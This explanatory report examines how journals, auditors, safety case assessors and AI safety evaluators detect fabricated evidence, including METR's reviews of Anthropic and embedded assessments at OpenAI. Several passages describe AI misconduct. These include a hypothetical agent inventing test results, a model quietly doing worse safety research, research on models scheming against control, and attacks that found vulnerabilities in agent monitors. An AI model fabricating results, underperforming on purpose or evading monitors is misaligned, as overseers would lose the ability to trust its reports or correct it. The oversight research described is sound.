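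Pay and feedback may do more than warnings to help people reject faulty advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Ordinary reviewers seldom learn what they missed.

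### Could a reviewing body test itself?

Airport security has an established way of giving such feedback, called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. It tells screeners who flag the picture that it was a test, and also notifies those who miss it. Managers can then calculate each screener's detection rate. Screeners also see threats more often, which should reduce the rare-target effect.

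A good score on these images doesn't prove that the whole checkpoint works. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried weapons or mock explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the United States had used projected images for years. The images test whether a screener recognises a threat on a screen, while the investigators also tested body scanners and hand searches. Similarly, a court that planted invented case names would not learn how well its clerks catch real cases cited for the wrong point.

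A journal could plant invented references in manuscripts to estimate how many real fabrications its checkers miss. Suppose it plants 50, and the checkers find 35 of them, or 70%, along with 14 real fabrications. If they are equally good at finding real ones, the manuscripts contained about 14 ÷ 0.70 = 20 real fabrications, and the checkers missed about 6. With only 50 planted references, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 56% and 81%, so the number of real fabrications could be roughly 17 to 25.

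This calculation depends on the planted references being as hard to find as real fabrications. It would be better to have current AI models draft text in the journal's field and plant the references they happen to invent than to copy fabrications from past scandals, which may be easier to find than average because somebody caught them.

A planted fake could also do harm. A judge might rely on an invented case, or a reviewer might blame an author for a reference that the journal had added. The organisation would need to list every fake it planted and remove them all before anyone made a decision. Courts could limit the risk by giving clerks altered copies of briefs from closed cases. Godlee's experiment avoided the risk to authors by using a paper that the BMJ had already accepted.

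Reviewers may resent the deception. Martyn (2003), who helped run Godlee's experiment, discusses it in *Peer review* through an imaginary conversation between Socrates and a journal editor. The editor says that a few reviewers felt tricked and wrote angry letters. Socrates replies that many reviewers also submit papers to the journal, so they ought to welcome an attempt to improve how it selects papers, and he suggests auditing reviewers' performance. The editor also estimates that a review takes at least a couple of hours, which implies that the 221 reports took over 440 hours. Adding a few fake references to papers that people are already reviewing would take much less of their time.

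A journal could reduce the resentment by announcing that some manuscripts contain tests, without saying which. Reviewers might then look up more references. The measured detection rate would no longer describe review as it was before the tests, but reviewers would probably catch more real fabrications.

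## Do audits and audit inspections catch fabricated evidence?

Audit inspections can't show how often auditors miss fabricated evidence, because inspectors mostly don't look for fabrication. They read the audit firm's file and judge whether the evidence in it was enough to support the firm's opinion on the accounts, so a convincing forged bank statement will usually count as good evidence.

### Who returns to the source documents

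Up to five groups of people examine the evidence in a listed company's audit.

| Layer | What they do | Do they go back to the sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit staff | Ask banks and customers to confirm balances, count stock, compare invoices with the ledger | Yes, usually for a sample |
| Engagement partner | Supervises the staff, reviews their work and signs the opinion | Occasionally, but mostly reads the file |
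| Engagement quality reviewer | A senior auditor from outside the team, who reviews the main judgements before the firm issues its opinion | Rarely, reads the file and questions the partner |
| Firm's internal inspectors | Review a selection of finished audits | Rarely, read the file |
| Regulator | Reviews a selection of finished audits | No, reads the file and interviews the team |

The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), reviews only certain parts of each audit it selects. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors who suspect a problem discuss it with the audit firm and may ask for more of its documents, but they have no direct access to the audited company's managers or books. The PCAOB also warns that it does not design inspections to find every deficiency, even in the audits it reviews.

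Later reviewers therefore depend heavily on the audit staff. If the staff accept a forged bank letter, everyone who reviews the file after them finds a letter that supports the balance.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets, in accounts that trustees managed for it in Asia. The money did not exist. EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade and had approved its financial statements every year up to 2018.

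EY's audit staff had the best chance of finding out that Wirecard's evidence was fabricated. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that from 2016 to 2018 they did not ask OCBC, a Singapore bank that supposedly held much of Wirecard's cash, to confirm the balances directly. They relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. A Singapore court later convicted the trustee of falsifying balance letters.

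EY's partners signed the accounts on this evidence, and the quality review that European rules require for audits of listed companies did not stop them. In 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the 2016 to 2018 audits. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients.

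Other authorities were slow too. In early 2019 BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, asked a private panel that checked company accounts to examine Wirecard. The panel, which reportedly gave most of the work to one person, had not finished when Wirecard collapsed. BaFin also filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists who had reported on suspected accounting fraud at the company.

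The newspaper kept publishing, partly using documents from a whistleblower, and in October 2019 Wirecard hired KPMG for a special audit. The following April, KPMG reported that it could not verify about €1 billion of the cash. In June 2020, during EY's audit of the 2019 accounts, the two Philippine banks that by then supposedly held the money said the documents for the deposits were fake and Wirecard was not a customer. Wirecard filed for insolvency that month.

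The banks' answers exposed the fraud, and EY could have asked OCBC the same question years earlier. A careful reviewer could have noticed that the file had no reply from the bank itself. But file review is worse at finding false documents than missing checks, so the reviewer would probably not have caught a good forgery of that reply.

### What the rules say about electronic evidence

The American standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, treats evidence that auditors get directly from an independent source as more reliable than evidence that comes through the company, and originals as more reliable than copies. Auditors need not be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work if something suggests that a document is not genuine. International standards similarly let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they have a reason for doubt. Generative AI makes this approach riskier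 because a forger can now easily produce an invoice or bank statement with no obvious flaws.

One of two rules that the PCAOB has tightened concerns electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor, such as a bank statement in PDF form. For financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, the auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must either test whether the company changed it or test the company's controls over it. This should help auditors catch altered statements, but it may not help when the outside source is part of the fraud, as Wirecard's trustee was.

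The other rule is a new standard on confirmations, AS 2310, which covers financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. Auditors must normally confirm cash with the bank that holds it or otherwise get the information directly from that bank. Screenshots from a trustee would not be enough. The PCAOB's 2025 inspections generally covered financial years ending in 2024, so their results can't show whether firms follow the new rule.

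Auditors must also document their work. Under AS 1215, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit should be able to tell from the file what the team did, what it found, who did the work and who reviewed it. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has said that the audit file must document tools that use AI. These records can help an inspector trace an error to a person or a tool, but they can't show that a bank statement is genuine.

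### The latest inspection results

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 inspections of the six largest American firms. The main measure is the share of audits with a deficiency so serious that the PCAOB believed the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The counts below come from Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

| Firm | Seriously deficient, 2024 inspections | Seriously deficient, 2025 inspections |
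|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| BDO | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| Total | 81 of 312 (26%) | 39 of 312 (13%) |

Results elsewhere are worse. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that the PCAOB found problems in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, and in about half of those it inspected at eight mid-sized firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the PCAOB found problems in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits it inspected in 2025.

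Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) lists 48 risk-based selections, 12 random ones and 4 by a team that looks at emerging topics. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) list the same mix. In the 2023 to 2025 inspections of these three firms, 19% of the audits chosen for risk had serious deficiencies, compared with 9% of the others.

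The overall rates therefore can't be applied to all of a firm's audits. The randomly selected audits would be a better guide, but there are too few. At most one of the 36 at these three firms in 2025 was seriously deficient, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* covers 116 audits inspected in the 2025/26 cycle, 103 of them at the six largest British firms. The FRC judged that 79% were good or needed only limited improvements, the same share as the year before. Three needed significant improvements, down from ten. At Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, at least 89% of the inspected audits were good or needed only limited improvements, compared with 50% at BDO and 46% at firms outside the largest six.

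The FRC also chooses which audits to inspect mainly by risk and importance, but this year it added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms. It found no significant difference in quality between the two groups. The British and American percentages aren't comparable because the two regulators grade audits differently.

### Why a deficiency is not a missed forgery

One of Deloitte's three deficient audits was of an unnamed consumer goods company. The PCAOB found that the auditors had not tested any controls over the prices that some business units used to record revenue, and that some of their samples at one unit were too small. The sales may all have been real, but the auditors had not done enough work to know.

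British inspectors most often criticised auditors' work on impairment, which involves judging whether a company should reduce the value of an asset in its accounts. They usually complained that auditors had not properly evaluated or challenged the company's assumptions.

Few deficiencies turn out to involve wrong accounts. EY and PwC together had 28 seriously deficient audits in the 2024 inspections, and two of these led companies to restate their financial statements. The number of wrong accounts could be higher, since the PCAOB says it often can't tell from the auditor's file whether the accounts are wrong. An audit can also contain a forged document and have no deficiency, if the team followed the rules and had no reason to be suspicious.

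The PCAOB found 39 deficient audits among the 312 it examined in its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms. All 39 should already have gone through both an engagement partner and a quality reviewer, because American standards require both. These earlier layers of review therefore let through at least 39 weak audits, but the share they missed is unknown because firms don't publish how many weak audits their reviewers corrected before signing.

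The FRC reports that when British firms investigated their own poor audits, common causes included senior reviewers and specialists getting involved too late, senior staff being too close to the detail, and teams relying too much on the previous year's work. That reliance is particularly relevant to forgery, because a team that accepted a false document last year may be more likely to accept a similar one this year.

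Internal inspection results look much more favourable than those of the regulator, the PCAOB. PwC's *Audit Quality Report* (2025) gives a compliance rate of 97% for internally inspected audits in both 2024 and 2025. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 16% of the PwC audits it inspected in 2024 and 9% in 2025. PwC's inspectors may be more lenient, but the PCAOB may also choose riskier audits and judge them by different criteria.

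A fairer comparison would use audits that both groups had inspected. The PCAOB says its inspectors may compare their results with a firm's internal review of the same audit work, but it doesn't appear to publish the totals. If it did, outsiders could estimate how many deficiencies internal inspectors miss, at least among those the PCAOB finds.

### Did audits improve, or did inspections get easier?

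The inspection results of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) improved so quickly that some people doubt them. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that the firms' combined deficiency rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The earlier trend would have put the 2025 rate at 14% to 17%. The post puts the odds of the latest drop happening by chance at one in 14,000, which the AI model Claude calculated and the author checked. A standard significance test on the published counts gives similar odds.

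This makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the audits or the inspections changed. The author suspects that the regulator became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, which could mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. Because the law keeps the process confidential, the author admits that this is speculation, but thinks it even more speculative to attribute the whole drop to better audits.

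Accounting Today reports that EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI. This may be partly true, but the other large firms improved in the same year, and it's impossible to tell from EY's rate alone how much AI contributed compared with training, staffing or a change at the regulator.

Inspectors may read fewer individual audit files in the future. The PCAOB's new board plans to concentrate on firms' systems of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, and the FRC is also putting more emphasis on those systems. This could help if inspectors test whether a firm has a reliable way of checking AI output against the sources. But a well-designed system doesn't guarantee that anyone contacted the bank, so inspectors would still need to read some files.

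### Do firms measure what AI does to audit quality?

The six largest British firms did not formally measure how automated tools affected audit quality, according to the FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025). Firms that monitored their tools mostly counted how many teams used the popular ones, usually for licensing. All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it widely, but their approval processes did not yet fully cover the risks specific to AI.

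The FRC gathered most of this evidence in 2024, when firms used generative AI mainly for chatbots and other productivity aids, so practice may have improved. The FRC's web version of the review has a warning that an AI tool converted it from the original PDF and that no human has verified the result.

Firms generally keep the approval records for widely used tools in a central office rather than in each audit file. An inspector who reads one file may therefore learn which tool the team used but not how the firm tested it. The FRC also found that firms generally relied on blocking unauthorised software and did not monitor whether teams used only approved tools.

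By July 2026 some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write audit documentation, though FRC inspectors had seen only limited use of it on actual audits. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms control its use. The PCAOB's specialist team had other priorities in 2025, such as work that firms outsource to offshore centres and the testing of cash flow statements.

The FRC issued its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* in March 2026. Barbour (2026), in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*, says that the guidance was not a response to known deficiencies in audits. The guidance lists hallucination among five ways a model's output can be faulty. It also warns that when one AI model coordinates several other components, the coordinating model may invent a conclusion and attribute it to one of them.

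Suppose such a system reports that a component compared 500 invoices with the ledger and found no exceptions, when no comparison took place. Someone would have to check the tool's logs or repeat the comparison to find this out, because no public database would help.

The guidance recommends human review, along with better system design, testing and staff training. This review is unlikely to be enough if the reviewer only reads the output. In the medical trial by Biro and colleagues, most doctors failed to adequately fix the errors in AI-drafted messages. An auditor reviewing hundreds of AI-written working papers would have a similar problem.

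### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The best-known case of AI fabrication at a large accounting firm involved consulting work, not an audit. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department accepted the report and published it in 2025. Deloitte called the work an "assurance review", but the report gave no opinion on any accounts, and the rules for company audits did not apply.

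Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor with a book that seemed outside her field. The book did not exist. Rudge found up to 20 errors, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

The department published a corrected version in October 2025, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used a version of the AI model GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

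A similar case emerged in Canada the next month. The Independent, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported at least four false citations in a health workforce plan that the province had bought from Deloitte for nearly C$1.6 million. Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, and it stood by its recommendations.

A government buys this kind of report partly for the research behind it. The recommendations can be sound even when some of the references are invented, as the NeurIPS board argued about its papers, but officials can't easily tell which recommendations depended on the false sources. In both cases the firm and its client could have looked up the references before publication, but it took an outsider to expose the errors.

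There seems to be no public case of a regulator or public audit office finding AI-invented evidence in a statutory audit (one required by law). This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the PCAOB does not name the companies whose audits it criticises, and it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Rudge could check Deloitte's references because the Australian government had published the report, but audit files stay private. An invented document in one would probably come to light only if an inspector, a lawsuit or an insolvency led somebody to contact the supposed source.

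## Can safety case reviewers check evidence that AI helped produce?

A safety case reviewer may be able to rerun a test, whereas an audit inspector can't go back and count last year's stock. Rerunning a test would expose most invented results, but it takes time, equipment and access to the system, so reviewers mostly read what the developer has written. Nobody appears to have measured how often these reviewers miss fabricated evidence.

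### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots on city pavements. In its safety case, the company claims that fewer than one in 1,000 people who step into a robot's path will go undetected. The main evidence is a log of 3,000 trials on a closed track, in which the robot detected the person every time.

The company has to show that this log supports the claim. If the robot's true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so after 3,000 trials with no misses, the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about one in 1,000. The company must also show that people on a test track behave like people on a street, and it cites a published study of pedestrians to support this.

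Now suppose an AI agent was running the trials, the equipment failed after 300, and the agent made up the other 2,700 results. An assessor who redoes the calculation from the log will get the same answer as the company. But the 300 genuine trials support a miss rate of only one in 100, which is ten times worse than the company's figure.

| Evidence | What could be false | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
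| Log of track trials | Trials that never took place | Raw sensor files, or repeating some trials |
| Simulation of streets at night | Runs that never finished, or a summary that doesn't match them | Rerunning the simulation with the same settings |
| Study of pedestrians | A paper that doesn't exist, or doesn't support the point | Finding the paper and reading it |
| List of hazards | A hazard marked as fixed when nobody fixed it | Inspecting the robot |

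The assessor can look up the pedestrian study in the same databases a journal would use. No public database lists test runs, so for everything else the assessor has to ask the company for its files, its software or a robot.

### What assessors do with a safety case

In industries such as rail and defence, companies often hire an independent safety assessor. The assessor looks for hazards missing from the safety case and weak steps in its argument, traces some of its claims back to the evidence, questions the engineers and may watch a few tests. A regulator may then review the case before deciding whether to accept it.

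Some regulators redo part of the analysis. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation examines a sample of a safety case in depth and can commission its own calculations. Recalculating is a good way to find a faulty calculation, but it may not reveal an invented measurement, because the new calculation can use the same measurement. There seem to be no published figures on how much of the evidence assessors recalculate or retest, and how much they only read.

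### The Nimrod safety case

Safety case reviewers sometimes don't read the evidence they are supposed to check. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a duct that carried hot air from the engines. The plane's safety case was supposed to identify dangers like this one.

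The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. The defence company BAE Systems had drawn up the safety case with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the plane, and another defence company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the safety case was produced between 2001 and 2005, long after the plane had entered service, and cost £400,000.

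BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The duct was among them. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE gave the other two organisations the misleading impression in 2004 that the task was complete.

The ministry's team and QinetiQ could each have discovered the truth from BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found that the ministry's team did not read them carefully, had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, and signed off the work anyway. The team later rated the risk from the duct as "Tolerable". QinetiQ did not read the reports. It sent somebody inadequately briefed to the main handover meeting, and then supported closing that phase of the work.

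Three organisations took part in the Nimrod safety case, but nobody outside BAE checked it properly. Many of the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Each organisation was probably also reassured by the others. BAE, the manufacturer, had told the ministry's team that the job was finished, and QinetiQ, the team's adviser, had not objected. To QinetiQ, the team seemed satisfied.

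This happened without any fabrication. The unfinished hazards were in the reports, where a careful reader would have seen them. An invented test result would be much harder to notice because it would look like finished work.

There was also evidence outside the paperwork. In November 2004 the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call". A reviewer who asks what has gone wrong with the aircraft can sometimes catch a mistake that nobody would find in the documents.

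Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* explains that Haddon-Cave criticised a culture of "paper safety" and proposed that safety cases should be short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the system. Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) reports that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Language models make it harder to keep documents short, since a company can now produce hundreds of fluent pages in an afternoon, which the assessor still has to read.

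### How well do reviewers find flaws?

Research on safety arguments has mostly described flaws rather than measured how many reviewers find. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), William Greenwell and colleagues classified reasoning errors, drawing partly on a survey of real safety arguments. The taxonomy helps reviewers know what to look for, but the paper doesn't give a detection rate.

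Early research on language models also focused on the argument. In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), Mithila Sivakumar and colleagues had GPT-4 write safety cases and found its arguments moderately accurate and reasonable. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Usman Gohar and colleagues used language models to look for objections to the safety arguments for two systems, and found both known objections and new ones. This kind of check might well turn up the objection that a closed track is unlike a busy street, but it could not show from the safety case alone that 2,700 of the trials never happened.

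No published study appears to report how often safety cases submitted to regulators contain fabricated evidence or how often reviewers notice it. The planted-error experiments at medical journals are a poor guide to either rate because reviewers could see those errors in the text.

A seeded test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could take an old safety case, replace one genuine test log with an invented one that fits the argument equally well, and give the case to assessors who can ask for the original files. The researchers should record both whether each assessor found the fake and whether they asked for the files, because an assessor who never asks has almost no chance of finding a well-made fake.

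### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI developers now write documents that resemble safety cases for their own models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes Risk Reports in which it argues for a conclusion about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed parts of these reports since 2025.

For its first review, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and other material Anthropic had not published, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

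METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR also found faults in the survey itself and expected Anthropic to change the public version after the review, according to its summary (METR, 2026). A careful reader can find this kind of weakness without repeating any tests.

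Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. Anyone who relied on the company's description of the safeguard during those months would have believed something false, although nobody had fabricated it. Testing the safeguard would have been the best way to discover the gap.

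#### What METR disputed

METR had far more access for its review of the August report's section on automated research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

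METR also read the private version of the August report, which differed from the public one in an important way on how much AI had sped up work. Publicly, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

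The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to a factor of two and how uncertain the company was. A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

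METR found the discrepancy by comparing the public version with the private one, which nobody with only the public version could have done.

#### What METR recalculated

METR published a broader assessment on the same day, November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

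Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

METR therefore did its own calculations instead of copying Anthropic's and tested how much the results depended on its assumptions. But Anthropic supplied the scores for its unreleased models. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to those models, so it could not rerun the benchmarks. If a score had been wrong, METR's trend would have included the error.

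The other evidence gave METR some protection against false results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, including measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model. Inventing one benchmark score would be easy, but making it agree with all this data and with what staff said in interviews would be much harder. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic tried to do this. An AI agent's accidental error might also show up as a mismatch if somebody compared the right records.

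#### What the public can check

Outsiders can check much less. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because this confidential information could help other AI developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

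METR itself says this left readers depending on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic may have good reasons for secrecy, but anyone who wants to review METR's review is now in the same position METR would have been in with only the public risk report. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, suggests Congress should demand the full version.

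Even the public version was useful. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she thought it showed Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted text. She notes that Anthropic had said in a securities filing earlier that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

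### The new access terms

Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both announced longer-term arrangements for outside assessors to work inside the company.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR staff have company equipment, office space and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to redact some sensitive information, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. The terms were considerably more restrictive for a lighter review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Those reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic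 had the right to block publication, though it did not use that right or redact anything.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four assessors in the programme that followed in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope.

- Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They would investigate whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
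- Transluce, a research organisation, agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices reviewing the company's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it wants to know how well these tests capture what models actually do.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

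In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models might act against users or whether the safeguards would detect this.

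Outsiders can't easily judge who is right about the scope, but the public at least knows about the disagreement, as Apollo had insisted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Without such a right, an assessor who saw very little could publish a reassuring report, and readers might assume the assessor had seen everything.

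### Which reviewers can rerun the evidence?

| Arrangement | What the reviewer can use | Company's control over publication | Could the reviewer rerun the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction | No |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data, private report, interviews | Redaction | It could redo calculations, but not the benchmark tests |
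| METR's team under Anthropic's new terms | Most of the tools that Anthropic's risk team has | Some redaction, no veto | Probably, for much of it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use, with the scope in dispute | Apollo can describe its limits publicly | Depends on how the dispute ends |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment evaluations | Transluce expects to publish its findings | Possibly, for those evaluations |

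Anthropic's new terms look the most promising for rechecking evidence, since a reviewer with the risk team's tools should be able to open the original logs and repeat some of the tests. METR may not do so, because six people can repeat only a small part of the company's work and may reasonably prefer to look for risks that Anthropic has missed.

All of these arrangements also depend on the company's consent. Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's acceleration assessment. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board could ask for an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August one. American audit inspectors, by contrast, have legal power to demand an audit firm's files.

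METR has already tested some safeguards directly. In work published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results, which METR published in October. If a company's safety case had claimed that its monitors were reliable, these attacks would have tested that claim better than reading the test results the company chose to include.

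OpenAI has now adopted safety cases under that name. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. At each review, reviewers could choose a few important results at random and rerun them, without telling the model or the team in advance which ones. This would take less work than repeating everything, and would have a fair chance of catching an AI agent that had invented results.

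Rerunning a test helps only if the test was well designed, because a badly designed test can give the same reassuring result every time. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Poor work can be free of false statements, so checking facts may not expose it.

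## What do automated citation checkers find and miss?

Software can look up a citation in seconds. In published experiments, the better checkers find more than nine in ten invented cases and references, but they also flag many genuine ones. They are less reliable at detecting when a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

### How a checker works

A thorough checker goes through six steps.

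| Step | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Finds the citations in a PDF or other file | It misses some, or mistakes part of a table for a reference |
| Parse | Splits each citation into title, authors, date and identifier | A lost space or line break corrupts the identifier |
| Query | Searches databases for the source | The source is genuine, but the database lacks it |
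| Compare | Decides whether the record matches the citation | Strict matching rejects a real paper whose title has changed, and loose matching accepts an invented one with a similar title |
| Search more widely | Looks on the web for anything unresolved | It finds only other documents that cite the same invented source |
| Read | Compares the source's text with the claim | The text isn't freely available, or the software accepts a passage on the same topic |

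Many tools leave out the last step. Diletta Abbonato's *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a tool that searches the Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex databases and returns a result within seconds, but it only tests whether the reference is real.

Errors in the first two steps can ruin a study. In January 2026, Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University in Turkey reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader questioned the figure, he withdrew it in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) and blamed his own software. The software had extracted the references from PDFs, often joining an identifier to the text after it, and had recovered no citations from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 citations it had classed as phantoms was fabricated.

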